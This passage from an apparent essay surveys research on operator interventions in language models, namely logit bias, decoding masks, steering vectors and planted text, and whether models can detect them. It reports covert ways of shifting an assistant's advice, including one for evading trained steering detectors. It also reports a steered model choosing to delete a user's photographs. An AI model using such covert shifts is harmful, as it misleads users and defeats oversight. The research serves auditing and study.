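Steering applied a few layers before the output can still amount to a logit edit, as Yuan and Vlachos found in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They studied a small Llama model that could not recognise contradictions. When told that Alice is married to Bob, it accepted that Alice is married to Alice, and it missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test.

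The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between successes and failures and added it at layer 13 of 16. When they applied it only to the kinds of question that the model got wrong, accuracy rose to 100%, as if they had repaired the model's logic. They then applied it to questions where the statement did follow, which the model had answered correctly 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4% because the model now answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions.

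A logit edit of 3 on the answer labels matched the steering vector's scores on the original test and on three other reasoning tests. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, so the researchers also steered each part separately. Steering only at the label had the full effect, while steering only during the reasoning had none.

The vector was almost bound to behave like this because the successes ended in "contradiction" and the failures in "entailment", so subtracting one from the other captured the difference between the two words. Yuan and Vlachos tuned the logit edit to match the vector's effect and left a direct comparison between the vector and the words' unembedding vectors to later work. The result doesn't extend to all steering, because a vector that makes an economist claim to come from São Paulo does more than favour one label. But "an edit to the model's internal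 state at layer 13" and "3 points on one word" can describe the same intervention, which is awkward for anyone who ranks interventions by where they are applied.

### When one fixed edit is enough

Unlike SHIM's correction, which changes at every step, the logit bias that providers offer stays fixed throughout a reply. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows when a fixed edit is as good as the best edit that changes from step to step.

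They suppose that the operator gives each finished reply a reward $r$ and wants high rewards without moving the model far from its baseline. The ideal amount to add to the logit of token $y$ is then $\log Z$, where

$$Z(x, y_{<t}, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far, and the average is over the ways the model might continue after $y$. A larger $\tau$ keeps the result closer to the baseline. If the operator accepts only valid replies and treats them all alike, $Z$ reduces to the chance of a valid ending, which is the factor SHIM estimates.

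A fixed list of numbers $\delta$ gives the ideal result if

$$\log Z(x, y_{<t}, y) = \delta(y) + c_t(x, y_{<t})$$

The term $c_t$ is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The condition means that the ideal correction must change each token's logit relative to the others by the same amount at every point in every conversation. That may be roughly true if the shop wants shorter replies. It is false if the shop wants to sell warranties, because "Yes" helps the sale after "Is it worth having?" but loses it after "Should I cancel it?"

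Learned logit biases produced modest gains. One raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of maths problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. Another shortened its answers from an average of 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut them to 466. The bias that Cohen and colleagues learned for accuracy mostly favoured digits, mathematical layout and a clear stop, and discouraged restating the question. A fixed edit is good at changing habits of phrasing, but it can't supply judgements that depend on the case, such as which theorem to use.

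### The mouth and the mind

Özgü and colleagues describe SHIM as leaving the language model untouched, and *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes masking as working on an unmodified model. One could conclude that edits to the output constrain what the model says without changing its internal computation. Whatever the model has computed about the warranty is still in its activations, and the shop has changed only the output word.

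This holds only for a single token, because every layer processes the emitted token at the next step. A model forced to write "Yes" then has to continue a reply that already recommends the warranty.

Even a constraint on punctuation can affect a model's answers to maths problems. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) had Mistral 7B solve school maths problems and answer in JSON. Models often give the highest probability to a single token that covers two pieces of the format, such as a space and a quotation mark. A crude mask rejects this token because it checks for one piece at a time, even though the resulting text would be valid. The model then has to produce the same format from less probable tokens. Accuracy was 41.5% without a mask, 30.8% with the crude mask, and 41.8% with a mask that allowed every token sequence that produces valid text.

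*The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers a general explanation. A small model may need to write down intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces them into fields designed for software. The risk is that the model gives a wrong answer in a valid format.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a remedy in which the model first writes a draft without the mask, then writes a masked version with the draft in its context. On school maths problems requiring strict JSON answers, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may come from having more room to reason.

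Nguyen and colleagues are less pessimistic about masks. They found that constraining the reasoning itself can improve it and make the answers more accurate. If a model reasons by writing, masking its tokens constrains its reasoning, whether the effect is good or bad.

The mouth-and-mind argument is strongest when the operator intervenes at the end of a text. In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, the model had finished reasoning before the vector changed the label. The same is true when a Claude model concludes privately that the warranty is a bad deal and the schema then permits only "Yes". The model computes nothing from the forced word if the reply stops there, but it computes any later words from a text that includes it. Where in the reply the operator intervenes can therefore matter as much as the stage of the computation.

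Even where the argument works, it does little to show that the text is the model's own. If the model still assesses the deal as bad but the customer reads "Yes", the operator has changed the model's answer without changing its opinion. A steering vector that also changed the assessment would interfere more with the model's mind, but the answer would at least match the assessment.

### The mask that never binds

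Some masks forbid only what the model would not have written anyway. For example, the shop might ban the names of rival shops, which would not have come up in most conversations about washing machines.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that removing alternatives doesn't by itself remove responsibility. He compares two men who each decide to do something and then receive a terrible threat ordering them to do it. One panics, forgets his decision and obeys. The other would have given in to the threat, but acts on his original decision. Only the first has an excuse, because the threat explains only his act. There is no threat in the case of Black and Jones. Black never intervenes, and Jones's lack of alternatives "played no role at all in leading him to act".

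By the same reasoning, a mask that changes nothing takes no authorship from the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that a mask *intervenes* when it rejects a token that the model would otherwise have produced. Any mask that forbids tokens might intervene, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If the forbidden tokens have a total probability of 0.0001 at each of 100 steps, the mask will intervene in about one reply in a hundred. The other ninety-nine are like Jones's case, because the mask could have intervened but didn't.

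Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks Frankfurt's argument is bad and distinguishes two ways of controlling somebody. A *conditional* intervener acts once the person begins to make the unwanted choice. A *counterfactual* intervener acts on some earlier sign, such as a blush, before the choice begins. Somebody facing a conditional intervener can still begin to choose differently, so the example doesn't show that people can be responsible with no alternatives.

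A mask resembles a conditional intervener because it acts after the layers have run, when the logits may already favour "No". To be a counterfactual intervener, the shop would have to monitor the activations and steer as soon as they pointed towards "No". This might be feasible, since Zeng could read a Llama model's choice between rival instructions by about the tenth layer. The mask takes away less than such steering would, because the model can still arrive at "No" even though it can't write it. According to Vihvelin, Fischer dismisses an involuntary blush as a mere "flicker" of freedom. Logits that favour "No" are harder to dismiss, because they result from everything the model computed about the question.

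Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that these cases require something that could cause a person to perform an action they can't avoid, and that this contradicts what it means to act. If that also holds for models, it is wrong to say that the model would have recommended the warranty either way. The word "Yes" was certain to appear, but it would have been a recommendation only if the model had produced it without being forced.

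The five tests treat an idle mask very differently from one that overrides the model:

| Test | 3 added to "Yes" | "Yes" forced by a mask | Mask that never intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Passes | Borderline for "Yes", passes for the rest | Passes |
| Counterfactual | About one "Yes" in four passes | About one "Yes" in five passes | Passes |
| Expression | Depends on how the model usually advises | Depends on how the model usually advises | Same as without the mask |
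| Control | Passes if a good reason can still change the answer | Fails for "Yes", can pass for the rest | Disputed if the mask allowed only "Yes" |
| Endorsement | Unreliable while the edit is on | Uncertain | Same as without the mask |

As with steering, the endorsement test is unreliable for a logit edit because the edit is usually still active when the customer questions the reply.

The control test is the difficult one to apply to an idle mask. A ban on rivals' names leaves the model free to advise for or against the warranty, so it hardly affects the verdict. The mask that allows only "Yes" is harder to judge. The "Yes" about the fragile espresso machine failed the control test because the mask would have forced it whatever the facts. But Fischer and Ravizza ask about the process that actually led to the action, and Black played no part in the process that led to Jones's action. If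 an idle mask also plays no part in the process that leads to the opening "Yes", the opening passes the control test.

Frankfurt's example supports allowing this particular reply, but it gives the customer no reason to trust the reply. An assistant that can open only with "Yes" would also have said it for a $15 toaster, so the word is no evidence that the warranty is worth buying, even when the model would have produced it without that restriction.

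## Measuring the operator's share of a text

Most interventions fall between a mask that never blocks a token the model would have chosen and one that allows only a single answer. We could compare them by putting a number on the operator's share, and the obvious candidate is how much each intervention changes the model's probabilities.

### Counting a departure in bits

The standard measure of how far an intervention moves a model is the *KL divergence* of the new probabilities $q$ from the baseline probabilities $p$:

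$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For each token, the logarithm is the number of times the intervention doubled the token's probability, with halvings counted as negative. The formula averages these numbers over the tokens that the altered model writes. The result is in bits, whereas natural logarithms would give nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the shop adds ln 16, or about 2.77, to the logit of "Yes". This multiplies the odds of "Yes" by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1. The probability of "Yes" doubles twice, from 0.20 to 0.80, while "No" and "Depends" each halve twice, to 0.175 and 0.025. The divergence is therefore

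$$0.80 \times 2 \;-\; 0.175 \times 2 \;-\; 0.025 \times 2 \;=\; 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

A mask divides the probability of every allowed token by the feasible mass $\alpha$, so the log ratio of the new probability to the old is the same for all of them, and the divergence is $-\log_2 \alpha$.

| Intervention | No | Yes | Depends | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Add ln 16 to "Yes" | 0.175 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 1.20 |
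| Ban "No" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Allow only "Yes" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.32 |

The ban on "No" produces a larger KL divergence than the logit edit, yet fewer customers get a "Yes" under the ban. KL divergence measures how far the replies have moved from the baseline, so a larger value doesn't mean they serve the shop better.

A mask is the cheapest way to enforce a ban at a single step. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a short proof. If $q$ is the masked distribution and $r$ is any other distribution that avoids the forbidden tokens, then

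$$D(r\,\|\,p) = D(r\,\|\,q) - \log_2 \alpha$$

The first term on the right is never negative, so no way of enforcing the ban requires fewer bits than the mask. Forcing "Yes" also keeps "No" out of the reply, but it requires 0.58 bits more than the ban needs. Over a whole text, the mask can lose this advantage because step-by-step masking can end up far from the model's own distribution over valid texts (*AdapTrack*, 2025).

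The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Swapping them makes every mask's divergence infinite, because the baseline gives some probability to tokens that the mask rules out. A ban on a rival shop's name that had a probability of 0.0001 would then count as infinitely intrusive, whereas in the usual order its divergence is about 0.0001 bits.

### Forcing three replies in four

The shop can get exactly the same probabilities as the logit edit with a much cruder program. It forces "Yes" on three calls in four, chosen at random, and does nothing on the rest.

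Of 400 customers, the program forces "Yes" on 300 and the model draws the answers for the other 100, giving 20 "Yes", 70 "No" and 10 "Depends" on average. The expected totals are therefore 320 "Yes", 70 "No" and 10 "Depends", or proportions of 0.80, 0.175 and 0.025.

Only 20 of the 320 "Yes" answers, or 6.25%, were unforced. But the model would also have drawn "Yes" for 60 of the 300 customers whose answer the program forced, so 80 of the 320, or 25%, would have been "Yes" without forcing.

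Another program lets the model draw first, then keeps every "Yes" and replaces three in four of the other answers with "Yes". The model draws 80 "Yes" answers, and the program converts 240 of the remaining 320, so the totals are the same again. Like Black in Frankfurt's example, this program intervenes only when the model's own answer isn't "Yes", so 25% of the "Yes" answers are now unforced.

Suppose also that the shop finds a system prompt that produces probabilities of 0.80, 0.175 and 0.025, and a last-layer steering vector that raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.77 relative to the other two. The shop now has five interventions, covering all four places, that produce the same distribution. The KL divergence is 1.2 bits for each. Any other number calculated only from these probabilities and the baseline will also be the same for all five, so nobody can tell from such a number where the shop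 intervened.

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves a general version of this. For any target distribution $Q$ that uses only tokens the model could have written, adding $\ln(Q/P)$ to each token's logit turns the model's distribution $P$ into $Q$. For the shop, this means adding ln 4 to "Yes" and subtracting ln 4 from the others, which is equivalent to adding ln 16 to "Yes" alone. A developer could also train a model to produce $Q$ without an operator. Camargo is particularly concerned about companies that secretly shift an assistant's probabilities towards a sponsor's products. Someone who can only sample the replies may detect such a bias but be unable to locate its source.

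An auditor can better identify the method by varying the conversation. Suppose a customer asks about a $15 toaster, and the unaltered model would say "Yes" with probability 0.01. The logit edit raises this to 0.14, while the program that forces "Yes" in three calls out of four raises it to 0.75. But the shop could use a larger logit edit for toasters, so the test identifies the method only if the auditor can assume that the edit is fixed across conversations.

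The program's own records would settle the matter, but they also change the measurement. With the first program's records, an auditor would count 2.32 bits for each of 300 replies and none for the other 100, an average of 1.74 bits per reply. Someone who sees only the totals would count 1.2 bits per reply.

### Two ways to count a forced "Yes"

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when someone falls ill from one cause but would soon have fallen ill from another. Greenland and Robins distinguish two measures, which Gatto and Campbell explain in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (2010). The *etiologic fraction* is the share of cases in which the exposure contributed to the disease occurring when it did. The *excess fraction* is the share that would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure.

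If a forced "Yes" is a case, the first program has an etiologic fraction of 300 in 320, or about 94%, and an excess fraction of 240 in 320, or 75%. The difference is the 60 customers who got a "Yes" from the program and would have got one from the model anyway. The politer program has no such customers, so both its fractions are 75%.

Epidemiologists usually can't observe this gap. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, their standard methods generally underestimate the etiologic fraction by an unknown amount. We know the size of the shop's gap only because we know how the program works.

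Neither fraction is the right measure of the operator's share in every case. The excess fraction suits the counterfactual test, and a customer who wants to know whether the shop changed the advice needs this fraction. The etiologic fraction is closer to the control test. The 60 customers in the middle would have received the same advice anyway, but no reason they gave could have changed it.

The logit edit produces no forced replies to count, and even the 25% that would have been "Yes" anyway depends on an assumption about the sampler. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that what a model would have written on a particular occasion depends both on its probabilities and on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

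One possible sampler adds a separate random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-like curve, this reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Removing the edit and picking again with the same random numbers shows what the model would have written without it. The edit raises only the "Yes" token, so every "Yes" in the baseline is still a "Yes" after the edit, and the answer is 0.20 out of 0.80, or 25%.

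If the sampler draws fresh random numbers instead, the answer is 20%. It could even be 0%, if the sampler were built so that every random number that gives "Yes" without the edit gives "No" or "Depends" with it. This is just possible because the probabilities of "No" and "Depends" with the edit add up to 0.20 (0.175 + 0.025), which is the probability of "Yes" without it. Counting the replies would not distinguish the three samplers. The Gumbel method is a reasonable choice, but it leans towards finding that the model would have written the same thing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that actually appeared.

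In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) used the method to look for side effects. They had models continue the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, inferred random numbers that could have produced each continuation, and reused those numbers to generate text from an altered version of the same model. Even steering vectors for honesty or gender changed continuations that had nothing to do with either. They also edited the weights of GPT2-XL to move the Louvre to Rome. In one original sentence, a Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308. In the altered version, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The edit was supposed to change only the museum's location, but every later word depended on the new city.

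### From one word to a whole reply

The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the altered model writes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) locates a prompt's effect within a reply by keeping the reply fixed and comparing the next-token probabilities with and without the change to the prompt. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) uses much the same method to measure how much a model relied on a document it was given. A shop that ran its assistant's replies through the model with and without "recommend it" in the prompt would probably find a large divergence at "Yes" and very little at "machine" in "washing machine".

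For a mask, the sum is $\log(1/\alpha)$ added up over all the steps. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* calls it the "projection tax" and illustrates it with the equation $3(2x-1) = 81$. A mask required the model to answer in JSON from the first token. The feasible mass $\alpha$ was close to zero for the early tokens, because the model would otherwise have started with prose, and it never reached 0.53. The model answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$. When it could write a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14.

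The same paper tried to separate the mask's effect from the prompt's on a set of harder maths problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers for three of the six models:

| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the format | Same prompt, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points in any of the six models, and the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28 points. This is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that masks themselves do little harm, unless much of the loss comes from the lack of room for intermediate steps and not from the low feasible mass.

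A total in bits still isn't a share. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn it into one by dividing. They start from the *self-information* of a text $y$, which is $-\log_2 p(y)$, so that less probable texts contain more information. A person's input $x$ makes the text less surprising, and its share is the proportion of the surprise that it removes:

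$$\phi = \frac{\log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)}{-\log_2 p(y)}$$

People who gave the model a full draft to polish scored higher on the measure than those who gave it a summary, and those who gave it only a title scored lower still. Human judges agreed with the ranking on about 96% of 1,500 pairs of texts, although the researchers had chosen only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

The measure gives mixed results when applied to the shop's first word, with the warranty conversation as the baseline. A "Yes" has 2.32 bits of self-information. The prompt that makes it 80% likely removes 2 of these, so the shop's share is 86%. If a mask allows only "Yes", the share is correctly 100%. But if the model writes "No" despite the prompt, the shop's share is about −390%. The minus sign correctly indicates that the model went against the shop, but a share of a word's authorship can't be negative.

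Length causes another problem. Suppose a mask forces "Yes", and the model then writes fifty words of its own, totaling 60 bits of self-information. The shop's share of the reply falls to 2.32 out of 62.32 bits, or less than 4%, although the word it forced is the verdict.

### Steering that stays close to the baseline

Some researchers try to keep KL divergence low while steering a model. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add vectors just before the model computes its logits. They adjust the vectors to raise a reward, such as another model's rating of the reply, minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model.

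The exact divergence of a whole reply is difficult to work with, because steering one token changes the text that all later tokens depend on. The researchers therefore use an approximation. For small changes, the divergence at one token is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the baseline probabilities. If the shop adds $b$ to the logit of "Yes", this gives

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, b^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.08\, b^2 \text{ nats}$$

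With $b$ at 2.77, the formula gives about 0.89 bits, but the true figure is 1.2. Entesari and colleagues state that the approximation can fail for large interventions, and the shop's edit is large enough to cause this error.

They compared their method with others on 100 prompts, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Method | Best reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally invasive steering | 9.60 | 47.5 |
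| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on the vectors' length | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The minimally invasive vectors were about 70% as long as those with no penalty but caused less than a third of the divergence, so a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between prompts. The divergence was measured only on text that the unsteered model had written, so it leaves out any further drift once a steered model continues from its own words.

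Whether a steering vector is "minimally invasive" depends on where one measures the disruption. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) also looks for the least disruptive vector, but it measures disruption inside the model, by how damaging it is to disturb the activations in each direction. The two methods could therefore rank the same pair of vectors differently.

### Where bits and meaning part

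Suppose a model writing a soup recipe gives "pot" a probability of 0.97 and "saucepan" 0.03. Banning "pot" scores 5.06 bits, more than twice as much as forcing "Yes" in the reply to the washing-machine customer, but the recipe still makes the same soup. Suppose instead that the shop's assistant has written "For this machine, the warranty is", and gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "worth" 0.4. Banning "not" reverses the advice but scores only 1.32 bits.

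An experiment on the language of a model's reasoning shows the first kind of mismatch on a larger scale. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, gave a small model, Qwen 3.5-2B, 200 school science questions in English and steered it towards Chinese:

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
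| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Srivastav didn't report KL divergences, but the divergence for moderate steering must have been very large. Even if the unsteered model had a 1 in 200 chance of reasoning in Chinese, raising that to 98% would require a divergence of more than 7 bits. The model still answered four in five questions correctly. Most of the lost accuracy came from replies with no valid final answer. Of the 174 replies that had one, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering.

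The questions that led to invalid replies may have been harder than average, which would make the steering look slightly better in that last comparison than it was. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model reached it by the same reasoning. Still, the operator's effect on these texts counts as transformation when measured in bits, but mostly as translation when measured by correct answers.

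One remedy is to compare meanings directly. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues for this because two outputs can differ in their tokens and still mean the same thing. *The Attribution Blind Spot* makes such a comparison alongside its KL divergences by converting the answers with and without the document into vectors and measuring the angle between them. This method would probably treat "pot" and "saucepan" as close, but it can miss a small change that matters. Srivastav used a similar score to compare steered and unsteered replies, and some pairs scored as alike even though steering had changed important facts.

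The mismatch matters more if an operator is trying to keep the divergence low. A shop that rewarded warranty sales and penalised KL divergence would tend to get vectors that act where the model is almost equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No", since a fraction of a bit can change the answer there. The vectors would leave the model's phrasing, tone and choice of saucepan alone. The low score would show that the shop had changed the output probabilities very little, but the answers most likely to switch to "Yes" would be those for customers who would otherwise have narrowly received a "No".

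## Whether models can tell that they were interfered with

When a customer asks "Do you really think so?", the model's answer is evidence about authorship only if it depends on where the recommendation came from. The endorsement test could identify authorship if models disowned what an operator imposed and stood by what they wrote themselves, but not if they stood by anything that appeared in their own turn.

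The customer's question could mean "Did you write that?" or "Do you agree with it?" The answers can differ, since a minister can agree with a speech that an aide wrote. In most experiments, researchers ask models the first question.

### Concepts injected into activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models notice activation steering. Lindsey made a steering vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activations after "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average activations for other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about.

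A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected something, named the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a steered model that has already started writing about oceans could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. The models usually didn't notice weak vectors, and strong ones took over the reply. In one failed trial, the model said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after denying that it had detected anything.

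A shop's customers wouldn't tell the model to look for injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept. A vector that makes the model recommend purchases may also be harder for it to notice in a conversation about a purchase than an "ocean" vector is in a conversation about neural networks.

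### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may carry information about an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered the open-weights model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed. They then removed the steering vector and asked the model about the injection, so it could not rely on odd text or active steering. The probability that it would answer "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one.

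The researchers also applied the model's final scoring step to its earlier layers, a method called the *logit lens*. Several layers before the end, "yes" was far more probable after an injection than without one, but the last two or three layers weakened this signal. Adding a document about how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. The same document reduced the accuracy of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%. The results therefore depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the model's ability.

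*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) suggests how a model can lose such a signal before it answers. The researchers marked ten tokens in a prompt, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to name the affected token or answer "none". On average, the models named the right token in 44% to 66% of trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten, and correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without one. The researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best, so the first range is probably too high for concepts in general.

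They then looked for the attention heads responsible. A group they call *gate heads* affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer affect which token it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models reported a position less often, even if the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore report that it noticed nothing while still containing fairly precise information about the injection.

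Fine-tuning can teach models to report much of this information. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weights models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. None of the seven reported an injection when there was none.

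The training has two weaknesses if we want to use it to settle authorship:

- Detection worked only for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training. One of the trained models, Gemma 2 9B, detected 89% of vectors made with the training recipe and 1% of those from a method called principal component analysis. A shop might avoid detection by making its vector differently.
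- Detecting a vector did not help models resist it. Vectors for wrong answers to factual questions succeeded 14.1% of the time on the original Gemma 2 9B and 39.6% of the time on the trained version. Part of the difference arises because the original models more often produced gibberish under strong steering, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer.

A model with this training could correctly report that somebody had steered it and still recommend the warranty because of the steering. The report would help the customer but would not restore the model's control over its advice.

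### A consequential state that models don't report

Another group of researchers had found a direction in open-weights models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, published in November, added this direction to three models while they did neutral tasks. The models then had to say whether anything had changed, choosing from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. (The experiment didn't test whether models feel pain.)

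Steering changes what a model writes, so the model might report its state correctly just by rereading its text. Ferrara therefore also showed each model its own altered answer with no steering applied. The two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, almost never identified the state more often than they did from the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Leaving the vector on during the question made little difference at the usual strength, with at most 1.9% of reports naming pain.

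The activations still contained the information. Just before the report, a linear probe could separate pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After a little extra training, the two smaller models reported the state correctly on every held-out task.

The pain vector also changed what the models did. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It chose deletion at least 80% of the time with the pain vector and at most 29% of the time with the sadness vector. An operator can evidently reverse a model's decision without the model being able to report the interference.

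These models are much weaker than the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so the results don't contradict each other. But most operators can steer only open-weights models like Ferrara's.

### Telling an injection from a prompt

A model that reports an injection may have noticed only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's design, every trial was either normal or injected, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it into every response.

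They first let the models choose only between "injected" and "not injected". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the test in its original form, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injections on trials where only the prompt had changed. Three other models gave these results:

| Model | Reported an injection on normal trials | On injected trials | On prompt-only trials |
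|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when there was only a prompt as when there really was an injection.

The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. With different wording, Llama called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6% of the time.

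Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test can't show that models monitor their own activations, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would produce the same results. They don't conclude that models lack the ability, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two sources. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which did about as well when the prompt wrongly said researchers had fine-tuned its weights.

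Zou and colleagues object that noticing an internal anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. This may be right, but for authorship, the model's failure to identify the source matters more than whether its ability counts as introspection. If the shop's assistant said "something is pushing me to recommend this", the customer couldn't tell whether the shop had written an instruction or added a steering vector.

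The result also weakens an apparent advantage of prompts on the endorsement test. A prompt stays in the conversation, so a model can cite it, as Sutradhar and Roger's model usually did when it went along with a false fact. But the passage about the obsession was also in the conversation, and Gemma still attributed its effect to an injection about half the time.

### Words planted in a reply

An operator can also put words directly into the model's turn. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

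Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations at the sentence, before the planted word. The model more often answered that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the planted word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on what it had computed before the word appeared, as the endorsement test requires. But an operator who plants both the word and the matching activations can get the model to accept a word it would otherwise have rejected.

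In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B makes this comparison. They asked it to think of a food, planted the opening "Haggis is", and then had it judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. On five topics where the model reliably detected short planted openings, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

While a model writes, it stores information computed at earlier tokens for use at later ones. The researchers replaced the stored information for the user's question with information from a question about haggis. The probability of a correct verdict on whether the model had written the answer fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement could work even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model seems to determine whether it wrote something when it has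 to give the verdict, by comparing the text with a record of what it was going to write.

The same study found a less direct kind of recognition in instruction-trained models, which are more certain about the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models with about 70 billion parameters and roughly zero for models with about 2 billion. Llama-3.1-70B did not show the gap before it was trained to be an assistant. A representation of how surprising each incoming token is accounts for part of the effect. Changing only that representation did not change the model's verdict about planted text, so a model can use different mechanisms to react to foreign text and to report it.

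### Recognising planted text and resisting it

Stronger models also often fail to recognize planted text that contradicts their preferences. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They planted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these passages as not its own, depending on where they were planted, and never disowned text that hadn't been tampered with. With the most helpful prompt the researchers tried, it identified 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning.

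They also recorded *resistance*, meaning that the model's final answer moved away from the planted preference. These are the cases where Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other:

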